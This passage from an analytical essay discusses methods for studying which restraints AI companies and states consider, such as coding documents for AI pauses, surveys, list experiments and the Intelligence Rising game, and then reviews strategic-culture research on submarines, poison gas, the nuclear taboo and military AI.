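The same technique works on AI policies. In a map of Anthropic's published case against pausing alone, one arrow would run from a pause to less careful companies taking the lead, and another from there to greater danger. A separate path would run from a pause to more time for safety work, and from there to less danger. Because the two paths have opposite effects on danger, a coder would need to find a passage in which Anthropic weighs them before ranking the pause. A map can also show gaps in what a company has considered. If a map of all its documents has no arrow from its own restraint to a rival's, its staff may never have considered that a rival might follow.

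Consistency across texts is a hard test to pass by chance. Three strategies can be ranked in six ways, so seven texts ranking them at random would all agree only once in 6⁶ = 46,656 times. Such agreement would need an explanation, though later writers may simply have copied earlier ones.

Johnston found two rankings in the Chinese tradition. What he calls the Confucian-Mencian ranking puts accommodation first and treats force as a last resort. What he calls the parabellum ranking, after the Latin for "prepare for war", generally puts attack first and accommodation last. The Confucian-Mencian ranking was mostly an ideal. With one exception, the texts contained little on how to apply it, and several placed it in a legendary golden age. They seldom connected it to defeating an enemy. The parabellum ranking included a working rule, *quan bian*, or absolute flexibility, under which a ruler should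 attack when strong, and defend or make peace when weak until the balance shifted.

Johnston then mapped the policy papers in which Ming officials debated how to handle the Mongols. The officials' reasoning followed the hard-line ranking. They tended to describe treaties and static defence as temporary measures, and the dynasty acted more aggressively when it had a clear military advantage.

Johnston admits that a capability-based account also predicts that a state will attack when strong and bargain when weak, so Ming decisions alone cannot show that the texts mattered. He replies that hard-line reasoning persisted in China into the 1980s and 1990s, when the country faced fewer threats than at any time since 1949. That weakens a purely material explanation for modern China, but does little to weaken it for the Ming, who had Mongol armies on their border.

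The coding is also open to dispute. Joseph Esherick's review of *Cultural Realism* praised its rigour but found that Johnston tended to treat any advice to show restraint as a response to military weakness. Esherick pointed out that a political preference for peace might have kept the army weak. Johnston also counted attacks on Mongols who were raiding inside Ming territory as "offensive", which most people would call defence. *Sunzi, the Military Classics, and the Chinese way of war by punishment* (Stevens, 2026) describes the same seven texts as strategically defensive and tactically offensive. A coder who doesn't separate a war's purpose from the way an army fights it could use one passage to support either reading.

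### When two coders disagree

Researchers can find such problems early by having two people code the same passages independently. Suppose two coders mark the same 40 passages from AI companies' policies as "pause open" or "pause closed". They agree that 14 are open and 18 are closed. They disagree about the other 8, and each coder marks 4 of those as open.

| | Second coder: open | Second coder: closed | Total |
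|---|---|---|---|
| First coder: open | 14 | 4 | 18 |
| First coder: closed | 4 | 18 | 22 |
| Total | 18 | 22 | 40 |

The coders agree on 32 of 40 passages, or 0.80. Some of that agreement could be luck. Each coder marks 45% of the passages as open and 55% as closed, and two people who handed out labels at random at those rates would agree 0.45² + 0.55² = 0.505 of the time. Cohen's kappa, a statistic that the psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed in 1960, measures how much of the possible improvement over chance the coders achieved:

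κ = (0.80 − 0.505) / (1 − 0.505) = 0.295 / 0.495 ≈ 0.60.

Researchers often call this moderate agreement. Klaus Krippendorff, a leading writer on content analysis, advised against drawing even tentative conclusions from scores below 0.667 on a closely related measure. Comparing only totals would have hidden the disagreement. Both coders would report that 45% of passages leave a pause open, even though they classify a fifth of all passages differently.

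Kappa can be misleadingly low when an option is almost always closed, which is the case that matters most here. Suppose two coders agree that 36 of 40 passages are closed, and each marks a different 2 of the other 4 as open. They agree 90% of the time, but chance agreement is 0.05² + 0.95² = 0.905, so kappa is slightly below zero even though the coders may be competent. Researchers should report the raw table as well as kappa, and test their coders on a sample with enough open and closed passages.

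Many disagreements between coders come from unclear rules. Gold (2026), in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, reported that staff had urged the US government to slow AI development, but in their July 2026 letter they asked only for tools to control its pace. The coders need a rule on whether asking for the means to pause counts as accepting a pause. They also need to distinguish wanting a pause from thinking one is possible. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) reports that at the 2026 World Economic Forum, the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind both favoured slower development but doubted that an international agreement was feasible.

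When a passage rules out an option, coders should record the reason. Jeannie Johnson's *Strategic Culture: Methodologies for a Research Program* (2006) describes an unusually clear case. During the Palestinian uprising that began in 1987, Israel's military command publicly acknowledged that it could not carry out the operations needed to end the uprising without violating the norms of Israeli society. The command had considered the option and had the means, but a norm made it inadmissible. Companies are rarely so frank, and agreement between coders does not show that a document is sincere.

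### Asking before showing the list

A survey can separate options that people overlook from options they reject, provided the researcher asks the questions in the right order. Respondents first write down everything they think their organisation could do, for example if a test suggested that its next model was dangerous. Only then do they see a full list of options and mark the ones they would accept. Suppose that 100 managers at an AI company gave these invented answers:

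| Option | Managers who name it unprompted | Managers who accept it when shown the list |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay | 70 | 85 |
| Conditional pause | 15 | 65 |
| Year-long unilateral pause | 60 | 5 |

At least 50 of the 65 managers who would accept a conditional pause did not name it, which researchers would not learn if they only showed managers the list. Sixty managers named a year-long unilateral pause, but at least 55 of them would not accept it. If researchers only asked for ideas, that pause would look like a serious possibility.

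A manager may leave out an option for other reasons, such as thinking it too obvious to mention or too risky to put in writing. Listing options can also influence answers, because respondents may infer that sensible people support whatever is listed. In a 2025 poll of 1,509 American adults, 67% favoured a temporary pause on AI that can outperform people at most tasks, until stronger regulations are in place (Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* (2025)). The question began with the statement that some experts had proposed the pause. The result is good evidence that most Americans find a pause acceptable when someone suggests one, but it can't show how many had thought of it themselves.

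A list experiment lets researchers estimate how many people hold a risky opinion without anyone having to admit to it. Half the respondents see four harmless statements and report only how many they agree with. The others see the same four plus a fifth, such as "My company should stop training larger models." If the average is 2.1 in the first group and 2.5 in the second, about 40% agree with the fifth statement.

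This privacy makes the estimate much less precise. With 50 managers in each group, and a standard deviation of about 1 in the number of statements they agree with, the 95% margin of error would be about 40 percentage points. If the estimate were 40%, the true share could be anywhere from almost nobody to about 80%. The technique could work for the thousands of employees at a large AI company, but it can't produce a useful estimate for the few executives who decide when to train a model.

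### What surveys of experts and staff have found

Recent surveys of AI experts contain little of the two-stage evidence. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) comes closest to a full list of restraints, although it concerns only AI systems that have experiences of their own. AI researchers reported how far they agreed with a series of statements, and between 243 and 257 of them answered each of those below. Positive averages mean agreement.

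| Statement about AI with subjective experience | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Developers should adopt safeguards now | 0.79 |
| Governments should pass regulation now | −0.09 |
| Governments should discourage development and deployment | −0.53 |
| Developers should never build it | −0.70 |
| Governments should ban it | −0.91 |

These researchers accepted precautions that let development continue and, on average, rejected the options that would stop it. They might answer differently about a temporary pause on the largest training runs, which wouldn't affect most AI research. The ratings also can't show which restraints the researchers would have named if they hadn't been given a list.

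The best recent source on officials' views is the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and the Future of National Security* (2026). The institute asked 111 American national security practitioners and policymakers, including some serving in government, seventy questions, many open-ended (*What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*). A third expected AI to operate beyond human control within ten years, with no way to regain control. According to *Safety Takes a Back Seat*, the institute's summary, 40% saw at least a 5% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing 10 million people or more by 2050. Even if the institute had drawn the 111 at random, these percentages could be off by about nine points either way.

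Such answers make it hard to argue that American officials ignore restraint because they think AI is safe. But someone who expects a loss of control might favour a pause, a faster American programme or better defences, so asking officials about danger reveals little about which options they consider. The open-ended answers would reveal more if researchers coded them for which restraints respondents raised and which nobody mentioned.

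Experts' familiarity with the arguments also affects which options they could name. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many AI experts had little exposure to the main concepts of AI safety, and that the least familiar were also the least concerned about catastrophe. Such an expert might leave a pause off a list because they don't know the case for one. Low concern could also explain the unfamiliarity, since people who aren't worried have little reason to read about the subject.

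A survey's choice of respondents can exclude an option. In a discussion of *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines*, a commenter objected that most respondents came from one intellectual circle. The organiser called this a real effect but thought it less significant than the commenter suggested. Another participant then listed groups outside that circle, including campaigners for a pause. If a sample of "AI safety leaders" leaves out pause campaigners, support for a pause will look rarer among such leaders than it is.

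Petitions record only supporters' views. Employees who did not sign the July 2026 letter may have opposed it, feared for their jobs or missed the email. A random sample of staff at each company would reveal more about employees' views than another thousand signatures. Comparable evidence from China is even scarcer. In July 2026, *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* was still proposing a survey of American and Chinese experts on the risks of AI and the most promising remedies.

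### Intelligence Rising

In a scenario game, players take the roles of governments or companies and, unlike people answering a survey, have to deal with rivals whose choices change their situation. The economist Thomas Schelling, who ran crisis games for American officials in the 1960s, also observed that nobody can list the things that would never occur to them, but an opponent in a game can do one of those things.

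Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024), in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, drew lessons from 43 games of Intelligence Rising, the longest-running game about the AI race, played between September 2020 and July 2024. Four teams play the United States, China and two technology companies. In each two-year turn, a team divides its research effort between projects and chooses up to two other actions, such as passing a law or stealing a rival's secrets. Teams choose without knowing what the others have done that turn, and can keep their actions secret. A facilitator then decides what happens. The most advanced projects lead to "radically transformative AI", which would change society as deeply as farming or the steam engine did. A team that deploys it rolls dice to find out whether it is safe.

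In most games, the companies raced each other. They told governments that safety was important and then often neglected it. In the few games where teams agreed to slow down or to develop the technology together, someone usually cheated. No team ever delayed deploying radically transformative AI because of imminent safety concerns, although the facilitator explicitly offered the deploying team this choice in almost every game.

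The players turned down the delay after the facilitator raised it, so they had not overlooked it. Many of them also knew a lot about the risks. At least 39 of the 43 games included people working in AI development or governance, or training to do so. But the rules may explain the refusals better than the players' beliefs do. Near the end of a game, a team that could win by deploying first had little to gain from waiting. Real executives have to live with the results and face the same rivals the following year.

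If the games were independent, refusals in all of about 40 games would suggest that fewer than roughly 8% of similar teams would choose to delay. That estimate applies only to similar players under the same rules. In August 2026, OpenAI slowed development of its Astra model for safety, which would have looked unlikely to anyone relying on the game alone, although Astra was far less powerful than the AI in the game.

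Players sometimes paused earlier in the game, before anyone had built the most advanced systems. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that these pauses often led to better outcomes, while calling them perhaps less realistic. The outcomes are weak evidence for pausing, because the facilitators decided many of them. But the early pauses show that teams could choose restraint while winning was still some way off, which supports the suspicion that the approaching end of the game discouraged restraint later.

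The game is less informative about options that nobody raised. Players on government teams struggled to invent new policies and mostly reacted to problems that had already appeared. But teams had only two actions a turn, so a team might think of a treaty and still spend its actions on something more urgent. In 2023 the designers added a "policy tree" that set out possible ways of governing advanced AI, but the study excludes games that used it. Comparing the two versions would be worthwhile, because if teams given the policy tree chose restraint much more often, many earlier teams had probably overlooked that option.

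The study relied entirely on the memories of three facilitators, who had also helped design the game and write the paper. They had filled in a record form for only 17 of the 43 games. To reduce errors, a colleague who had not run any games gave each facilitator their own forms to reread, had them list their observations separately, and then led a session to group these into twelve patterns. However, the facilitators had exchanged lessons for years, so their lists were not independent. Their memories are most reliable for striking claims, such as that no team ever delayed, and least reliable for claims about how often something happened, such as that teams "usually" did it.

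The facilitators' impressions are poor evidence about China, because participants came mostly from Europe and the United States and many were less comfortable playing Chinese roles. The facilitators write that China took safety at least as seriously as the United States did, but this describes how these players imagined China.

Better records of AI games would allow firmer conclusions. In "Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button?" (2018), the political scientist Reid Pauly used declassified files from 26 American Cold War political-military games and found that elite players were reluctant to use nuclear weapons even against opponents who had none. Because the files recorded what players argued at the time, he did not have to rely on organisers' recollections. Organisers of AI games could keep similar transcripts and have them coded by researchers who did not design the games.

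### What insiders say in private

Interviewers can ask people why they never raised an option. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025, including seven at leading AI companies and four who had left them. Twenty counted the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Asked about red lines, meaning limits that should trigger a major response from developers or governments, the researchers were divided, but supporters and opponents alike thought they would be hard to define and enforce. Five clearly preferred transparency, such as mandatory reporting, and often brought it up themselves, so at least these five already had that option in mind.

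Interviewees also differed in what they felt able to discuss. Researchers at AI companies said they regularly talked about self-improving AI, with their leaders' encouragement. A doctoral student said that raising the subject at a university risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Someone who compared only published papers might conclude that academics had examined the idea and rejected it, when some had avoided it to protect their careers. But a company that encourages talk about danger may still discourage proposals to stop, so interviewers need to ask about both.

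Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and about one in seven agreed to take part. The first author developed the coding categories alone, so nobody could calculate a kappa, a measure of agreement between coders. Anthropic's model Claude sorted the transcripts for some of the charts. This was an odd choice for a study of opinions about AI companies, though other researchers could repeat and check the sorting. Seven interviews are also too few to establish that an opinion is absent. If a fifth of researchers at AI companies held some view, there would be a 21% chance (0.8⁷) that none of seven chosen at random held it.

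Watching people at work can reveal habits they would not think to mention in an interview. Carol Cohn spent a year among American nuclear strategists and described it in "Sex and Death in the Rational World of Defense Intellectuals" (1987). She learned their technical language to argue with them, but the more fluent she became, the harder she found it to express her own concerns. The strategists had no working term for peace, and the closest was "strategic stability", which referred to a balance of weapons. An observer at an AI company could similarly note whether staff ever discuss if a model should be trained, or only when. People may behave differently in front of an observer, though, at least at first.

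Leaks show some of what people say when they don't expect an audience. After Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, a colleague wrote in a staff chat, "It’s what we’ve all been saying" (The Irish Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026)). The newspaper drew on a dozen employees of leading AI companies, six of whom said that some workers were urging top executives to pause development until it had proper safeguards, a stronger request than the July letter made. Two people also said the companies feared antitrust trouble if they agreed to pause together. Executives at these companies had therefore heard the case for a pause by September, whatever their planning documents contained. The chat is weaker evidence about ordinary staff, because people choose which group chats to join and leakers choose which messages to pass on.

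Court cases can reveal older and less flattering records. In a May 2015 email that became public through Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Sam Altman told Musk he had been thinking about whether it was possible to stop humanity from developing AI. He had concluded that the answer was "almost definitely not", and that it would be good for someone other than Google to develop it first. The email shows, more clearly than any public text from OpenAI could, that one of its founders had considered the most sweeping restraint before the company existed and dismissed it because he expected others to carry on.

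Lawyers look for documents that help them win a case, so they may ignore a memo in which someone proposed a pause and nobody replied. Staff who expect lawsuits also learn to say sensitive things aloud instead of writing them down. As more internal messages reach the courts, the written record may become a worse guide to what people considered.

### A combined procedure

These methods work best together, in an order that keeps one from spoiling the next. To study how an AI company treats a conditional pause, researchers could proceed as follows:

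1. Engineers, lawyers and at least one specialist from a rival country draw up a list of feasible options before they read any of the company's documents.
2. Two coders go through public and internal documents, and record whether each option is absent, rejected or open, and the reasons for rejecting it.
3. Staff name options unprompted, and then say which items on the full list they would accept, both as things stand and if rivals verifiably stopped.
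4. Teams of managers play through a crisis. Half of them receive the list and half do not.
5. Interviewers ask about the discrepancies, and compare the answers with minutes and messages from a real decision.

Johnson would add a step before any of this, which is to find out who takes part in the decision and who has the last word. A survey of 1,000 engineers reveals little about a choice that five executives make. Once the researchers have their results, they can look for patterns such as these:

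| Evidence about a conditional pause | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Absent from internal documents, seldom named, accepted when shown | People overlooked it |
| Named, rejected now, accepted if rivals verifiably stop | People doubt that rivals would stop |
| Named, rejected even if rivals verifiably stop | A norm or the company's own interest excludes it |
| Rejected in public, but staff have prepared a plan for it | The company is posturing |

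The last pattern is hard to find because the plan is likely to be secret. A company can also posture in the other direction by praising a pause in public while making no preparations for one. Spending is a useful check in both cases, since a company that takes a pause seriously will probably have worked out what it would cost and which customers it could still serve. Secrecy limits even this check, because companies and defence ministries decide which of their current files to release. Johnston could read the Ming officials' policy papers because the officials had been dead for centuries. Researchers who find no record of a current discussion can't tell whether it never took place or the file was withheld.

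More data won't correct an error that comes from an assumption analysts share with the people they study. If everyone on the research team believes that China would never stop, nobody may put a joint pause on the list. Two coders who both think a pause is a fantasy can score a high kappa while misreading every reference to it. Johnston also warns of the reverse mistake, "maximum difference imaging", in which analysts exaggerate how strange the other side is. He thinks Americans and Chinese are especially prone to it when they study each other. Including someone from the other country helps, provided that person is free to disagree.

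Asking people about an option also makes them think of it. Managers who have seen a conditional pause on a researcher's list may raise it at their next meeting, so researchers get only one chance to find out whether those managers would have thought of it on their own.

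## Culture against capability in the choices of states

Documents, surveys and games can show that a government leaves an option out, but often not why. A country without autonomous weapons may find them repugnant, or it may lack the money and engineers to build them. Since the 1990s, scholars of war have tried to tell these cases apart, first by studying submarines, poison gas and nuclear weapons, and more recently military AI.

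### What a fair test needs

Researchers have to measure a country's culture separately from the behaviour it is meant to explain. If the only evidence of a cautious culture is that the country has few AI weapons, then caution can't explain why it has so few. Speeches, manuals or surveys from before the decision are better evidence. Researchers also have to separate capability from beliefs about it. Money, weapons and computing power are material, but a government's opinion that its rival is aggressive is a belief. A researcher who counts that opinion as part of the rival's strength may attribute an effect of culture to capability.

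The two accounts also have to predict different things if evidence is to help decide between them. Suppose a researcher starts out thinking them equally likely. If both accounts give a 90% chance that a weak state will make peace with a strong neighbour, seeing this happen, however many times, doesn't help the researcher choose between them. But if the cultural account gives an 80% chance that a strong state will make peace with a weak one, and the capability-based account gives only 20%, then seeing this happen once moves the odds to 4 to 1 in favour of culture.

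Two kinds of comparison can show whether culture or capability better explains states' choices. The first is between states with similar means and rivals but different cultures. Their choices should differ if culture explains them and match if capability does. The second follows one state whose means or rivals change while its culture does not. Its policy should change if capability explains it, and stay the same or at least change later if culture does. Real cases are messier, since no two states have the same neighbours and a war can alter a country's means and beliefs in the same year.

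### Gray against Johnston

Colin Gray thought that culture and behaviour were too entangled for anyone to measure them separately. Alastair Iain Johnston had limited strategic culture to ideas, which he coded from texts, so that he could check whether officials acted on them. Gray replied that "context" can mean what surrounds people or, from its Latin root, what weaves things together. Johnston used the first sense, in which culture influences decision-makers from outside. Gray preferred the second, in which decision-makers and their institutions are part of the culture and remake it whenever they act. Because strategists draw ideas from experience and gain new experience by acting on them, he thought any line a scholar drew between ideas and behaviour would be arbitrary.

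Gray also objected that Johnston had chosen his definition to suit theory-building. He admitted that definitions are neither right nor wrong, but argued that one chosen for that reason is unusually likely to mislead scholars. Gray's own definition, however, is circular, so it rules out any comparison with material causes.

Gray and Johnston were partly answering different questions. Gray borrowed the distinction between understanding an action and explaining it from the philosopher Martin Hollis and the political scientist Steve Smith. A historian who wants to understand why a British admiral in 1939 gave little thought to sinking merchant ships has to see the war as he saw it, habits included. Explaining why the British navy differed from the German one requires finding something that varied between them. Whether culture or capability matters more is a question about explanation, so it has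 to be tested on Johnston's terms, even if Gray's better describe how strategists think.

Gray accepted that early writers like himself had paid too little attention to the friction between cultural preferences and what a state does, and he advised scholars to try to combine the two approaches. He also doubted that ideas deserve to be called culture if they change from year to year, or even from decade to decade. Though he did not intend this as a test, it implies that a strategic culture should not closely track the balance of power. If a country's supposed culture becomes bolder whenever the country buys more weapons, the weapons probably explain the boldness better than culture does.

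### Submarines, bombers and gas

Jeffrey Legro's *Cooperation under Fire* (1995) comes closest to a fair test of culture against capability. Legro examined why Britain and Germany kept some limits on warfare after 1939 and abandoned others. He compared three explanations: the military advantage each side expected from escalating, the strength of the international rules, and the organisational culture of the armed services. He measured culture from planning papers, regulations, exercises and internal correspondence, much of this material from before the war.

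| Means of war | Rule in 1939 | What the services had prepared for | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submarine attacks on merchant ships | A 1936 protocol told submarines to see crews to safety before sinking their ships | Germany: attacks on trade. Britain: attacks on warships | Germany abandoned the rule within months; Britain kept to it until April 1940 |
| Bombing beyond the battlefield | No binding treaty, but both governments had promised restraint | Britain: attacks on the enemy's homeland. Germany: mainly support for the army | Britain began bombing German industry in May 1940; both later bombed cities |
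| Poison gas | The 1925 Geneva Protocol banned its use | Neither saw gas as a normal way to fight | Neither used it against the other |

The strength of the rules does not explain this pattern well. The submarine protocol was precise and both governments had accepted it, yet it was the first to collapse.

Expected advantage explains some of the outcomes. Germany had a small surface fleet and was fighting an island that imported much of its food, so almost any German government would have been tempted to attack merchant ships without warning. Expected advantage explains British conduct at sea less well. Germany depended on iron ore shipped from Scandinavia, but the British navy had given little thought to using submarines against trade and was slow to ask for permission to do so.

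Bombing is better evidence for culture. In 1939 British leaders believed that Germany had the stronger air force and that British cities would suffer more in an exchange, so they had good reason to keep the limits on bombing. But the Royal Air Force had justified its existence as a separate service by its ability to bomb an enemy's homeland, and Britain began a sustained campaign of that kind before Germany did. The timing also allows a material explanation, because the war cabinet approved attacks on the Ruhr on 15 May 1940, when German armies were breaking through in France and Britain had less to lose. The case also depends on how the German raids on Warsaw in 1939 and on Rotterdam the day before the cabinet's decision are classified. Legro treated such raids as support for ground troops, but a coder who classified them as city bombing would conclude that Germany escalated first.

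Fear of retaliation alone does not explain the restraint over gas. Germany had nerve agents that the Allies lacked, though some German officials wrongly suspected that the Allies had them too. But both sides also feared retaliation from bombers, and both bombed cities anyway. The armed services' attitudes to the two weapons may well explain the difference. Britain had ample stocks of gas, and in July 1944 Winston Churchill asked his military planners to study gas attacks on Germany. They advised against them. Churchill was unconvinced, but complained that he could not prevail against "the parsons and the warriors at the same time".

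### The nuclear taboo

Nina Tannenwald's *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007) examines why the United States did not use nuclear weapons after 1945, even against opponents who had none. She was looking for restraint that fear of retaliation could not explain. She argued that a taboo had developed, so that officials came to see first use as something a civilised country does not do. They became less willing to discuss using the weapons even as American capability grew, from about 300 warheads in 1950 to more than 31,000 in 1967. The United States did not use nuclear weapons in Vietnam, though it lost some 58,000 troops there.

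Her most persuasive evidence comes from people who resented the taboo. In March 1953, during the Korean War, President Eisenhower and his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, agreed in a private meeting that the "tabu" on atomic weapons "would have to be destroyed". They thought the weapons would be useful and had nothing to gain by inventing a moral obstacle in private. Their remarks are therefore evidence for the norm that is independent of the non-use it is meant to explain. But the armistice came four months later, so nobody knows whether the taboo would have held if the war had continued.

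In later wars it is less clear that nuclear weapons would have helped. A secret study by American scientists in 1967 found that small nuclear weapons would bring no decisive advantage in Vietnam, and would expose American bases if the other side obtained some and retaliated with them. Before the Gulf War of 1991, Defense Secretary Dick Cheney asked General Colin Powell about nuclear options. According to Powell's memoirs, he answered that they were not going to let that genie loose, but had his staff study the question anyway. They found that it would take a considerable number of weapons to seriously damage a single Iraqi armoured division. Powell's first reaction sounds like a taboo, but his staff's finding was a sufficient reason not to use the weapons even without one.

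In "Atomic Aversion" (2013), Daryl Press, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino tried to separate the two motives with an experiment that asked Americans how to destroy a terrorist laboratory in Syria. When nuclear and conventional strikes were equally likely to succeed, about a fifth of respondents preferred the nuclear one. When the nuclear strike was twice as likely to succeed, about half did. Many members of the public, then, set aside their aversion when the weapon is useful enough. Leaders, who would order a strike, may feel the aversion more strongly, as the reluctance of elite players in Cold War crisis games suggests.

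### Why Desch was unconvinced

Michael Desch reviewed the new cultural research in "Culture Clash" (1998) and thought that scholars had mostly chosen easy cases. Johnston's study of the Ming dynasty is an example because, as Johnston admitted, a theory of power predicts the same decisions. A similar problem arises with Japan's reluctance to rearm after 1945. Many scholars attribute it to a pacifist culture produced by defeat, but American protection also made a large army less necessary.

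Desch accepted that culture could explain why a state responds late when its circumstances change, why some states ignore their circumstances and suffer for it, and what states do when their circumstances leave several courses open. These are large exceptions for anyone studying excluded options, because a government whose circumstances allow it either to build a weapon or to do without one falls under the third. His verdict also depends on where he placed the burden of proof. He asked whether culture could replace theories of power, so cases that both explained equally well counted in favor of power. If he had asked whether theories of power could replace culture, the same cases would have counted in favor of culture.

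Ten years later, Twomey (2008), in *Lacunae in the Study of Culture in International Security*, found that research on national strategic culture still had the weakness Desch identified, which was that simpler theories often made the same predictions. Some scholars also presented behaviour common to most states as distinctive. Writers on China, for instance, have stressed its emphasis on seizing the initiative, which most armies teach. Twomey also judged that some of the studies were politicised.

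The research on military organisations that he preferred, including Legro's, addresses narrower questions, such as why a service avoids one kind of weapon or ignores one kind of data. In Lynn Eden's account of American nuclear planning, for example, analysts linked to the US Air Force systematically underestimated firestorm damage, though the evidence was easy to obtain. Eden traces the oversized arsenals of the Cold War partly to this bias. Rivalry with the Soviet Union can explain why the United States wanted many warheads, but not why its planners left fire out of the calculation.

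### Germany and Britain

Realist theories, which explain state behavior in terms of power and threats, predict that any country able to develop military AI will do so. *Multi-layered discourse shaping military AI*, a study from the University of Tartu in Estonia, set out to explain why some countries with the resources have done little. It compares Germany and Britain in order to hold material conditions roughly constant. Both are rich NATO members with strong research universities and arms industries, and both regard Russia as a threat.

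The study measured culture through public discourse, separating what officials say about a current policy from deeper layers of shared belief. These layers were strategic culture and "sociotechnical imaginaries", which are shared pictures of the future that a technology could bring. It then judged how widely each country used military AI by counting applications, consulting expert assessments, and looking for specific instructions, policies and doctrines. German discourse was cautious and use was limited, while British discourse embraced the technology and use was comprehensive. The study concludes that norms, ethics and identity explain the difference better than realism does.

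The result matches what a cultural account predicts, but two countries provide only weak evidence. By luck alone, the more enthusiastic country would have a one-in-two chance of being the one that uses military AI more widely. If five such pairs all matched the prediction, luck would be a poor explanation, since the chance of that would be 1 in 32.

The measures also overlap, because a defence ministry's AI policies and doctrines count towards both how officials talk about the technology and the scope of its use. A government that publishes an enthusiastic strategy could therefore score highly on both before it has fielded anything. The count of applications is less affected by this overlap, but the direction of influence is still uncertain, because officials with large programmes to defend have a reason to speak well of them.

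Germany and Britain also differed more in their means than their similar wealth suggests. For most of the 2010s Germany spent well under 1.5% of its national income on defence, while Britain spent about 2%. Britain also has nuclear weapons and a closer intelligence partnership with the United States, which gives it earlier access to American technology. Germany's culture of caution may itself explain its low spending, but material conditions still differed between the two countries, so comparing them can't show how much culture and capability each contributed.

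### What nine publics think

*Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports a survey in which the British were warier of military AI than Germans, the opposite of what would be expected if discourse reflected what a whole nation believes. The polling company Ipsos questioned 1,000 internet users in each of nine countries between 28 January and 2 March. Respondents rated six military uses of AI from 1 (not at all appropriate) to 7 (completely appropriate). The uses ranged from analysing satellite images to a defence system that finds and destroys enemy units without human intervention.

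Germans rated all six uses higher on average than the British did, with an overall average of 4.83 against 4.61. The gap is small, and people in different countries may use such scales differently, so this is not good evidence that Germans are keen on military AI. But nothing in the survey suggests that German caution comes from the public.

The survey measured attitudes to force separately, and the British were more hawkish than the Germans, as the two countries' reputations suggest. On a 7-point scale of agreement that war is sometimes necessary to protect a country's interests, the British averaged 4.77 and the Germans 3.43. Across the nine countries, more hawkish people were more supportive of military AI. By the survey's estimate, the difference in hawkishness should have made British support about 0.16 points higher than German support, but it was 0.22 points lower. The difference in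 strategic culture seems to be real, but it did not extend to attitudes towards military AI.

Only about 5% of the variation in support was between countries, and the rest was between people in the same country. Average support ranged from 4.61 in Britain to 5.39 in China, but a randomly chosen Chinese respondent would be more supportive than a randomly chosen British one only about two times in three. Differences in respondents' attitudes accounted for nearly half of the variation between countries. The best predictor was whether people thought AI was good for society in general, which has little to do with military tradition or material power.

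People also endorsed a stricter rule than they applied. In the seven Western countries, agreement that machines should never make life-and-death decisions without human control averaged between 6.05 and 6.17 out of 7. Yet when the same people rated the defence system that kills without human intervention, only the British average fell below 4, the middle of the scale. Americans averaged 6.05 for the principle and 4.31 for the system. Some may have considered a defensive system an exception. Even so, governments that treated support for the principle as a firm public veto would overestimate the opposition to such systems.

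The survey does not refute the Tartu study, because ordinary citizens do not write military doctrine. Jack Snyder defined strategic culture as something a country's strategists share, and German officers, ministers and lawyers could be far more cautious than German voters. The survey does count against the broader claim that whole nations differ so deeply over military AI that their governments have little choice. To test the narrower claim about strategists, researchers would have to ask defence officials the same six questions.

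### Three powers and 25 armed forces

Farrell and Payne, in *Artificial Intelligence and Strategic Culture*, expect culture to shape military AI at three levels: within organisations, within nations and internationally. They see early signs that the United States, Russia and China develop and use the technology differently. They also expect that groups of states and scientific communities may come to share ideas about which uses are appropriate and effective.

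This account of how culture works is reasonable but hard to test. The three powers differ in wealth, access to chips and recent experience of war, so a difference in their use of AI could have many causes. Including international culture makes testing harder still, because the account can then attribute differences between states to national culture and similarities to a shared international one. To make it testable, its proponents have to specify in advance which practices will converge and which won't.

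Researchers who compared 25 countries' armed forces in late 2023 and early 2024 found that all of them still took the same broad approach to AI, which relied on large amounts of data and kept humans in charge. Most wanted AI to improve what they already did, such as surveillance and maintenance, and few had explored new ways of fighting. This uniformity could have come from a shared norm, from the limits of the technology at the time, or from imitation, since many allies of the United States were copying its concepts so that they could fight alongside it.

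Material pressures can push countries with very different traditions away from the common approach. Ukraine had made machine autonomy a priority because jamming kept cutting the radio links between drones and their pilots. South Korea had kept humans in charge, but its armed forces were running short of young recruits, which could push it towards more autonomy. War also led Ukraine and Israel to loosen their rules for using AI in combat, showing that a norm that had looked settled in peacetime depended on how safe a country felt.

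Capability was a worse guide to how quickly armed forces adopted the AI available to them. Estonia has one of the world's most digital governments, but its conservative military was slow to take up AI. Canada has well-known AI researchers, but its defence organisation was so compartmentalised that it could hardly use the technology. Both obstacles lay inside organisations, where Twomey found cultural explanations most convincing. However, divided responsibilities are not always cultural, and a reorganisation might remove them without changing anyone's beliefs.

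### One country, four policies

A study of one country over time can show whether its policy changes when its circumstances do. In *The competence–control trade-off in military AI innovation*, Johansen and Kruck (2025) followed how the United States controlled the private companies that develop military AI, especially autonomous weapons, from the 1990s to the early 2020s. They argue that governments face a dilemma because strict control makes a company less likely to neglect what the military needs or let technology reach a rival, but also slows its innovation.

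Two pressures determine how a government handles the dilemma. Rapid technological change makes it more dependent on companies' skills, and strong rivalry with another power makes it want more control. Each combination of these pressures should produce a different policy.

| Period | Rivalry with China | Technological change | Main form of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1990s | Moderate | Moderate | Joint projects with companies |
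| 2000s to mid-2010s | Moderate | Strong | Voluntary guidelines |
| Mid to late 2010s | Strong | Moderate | Expertise built up inside government |
| Early 2020s | Strong | Strong | Binding rules with penalties |

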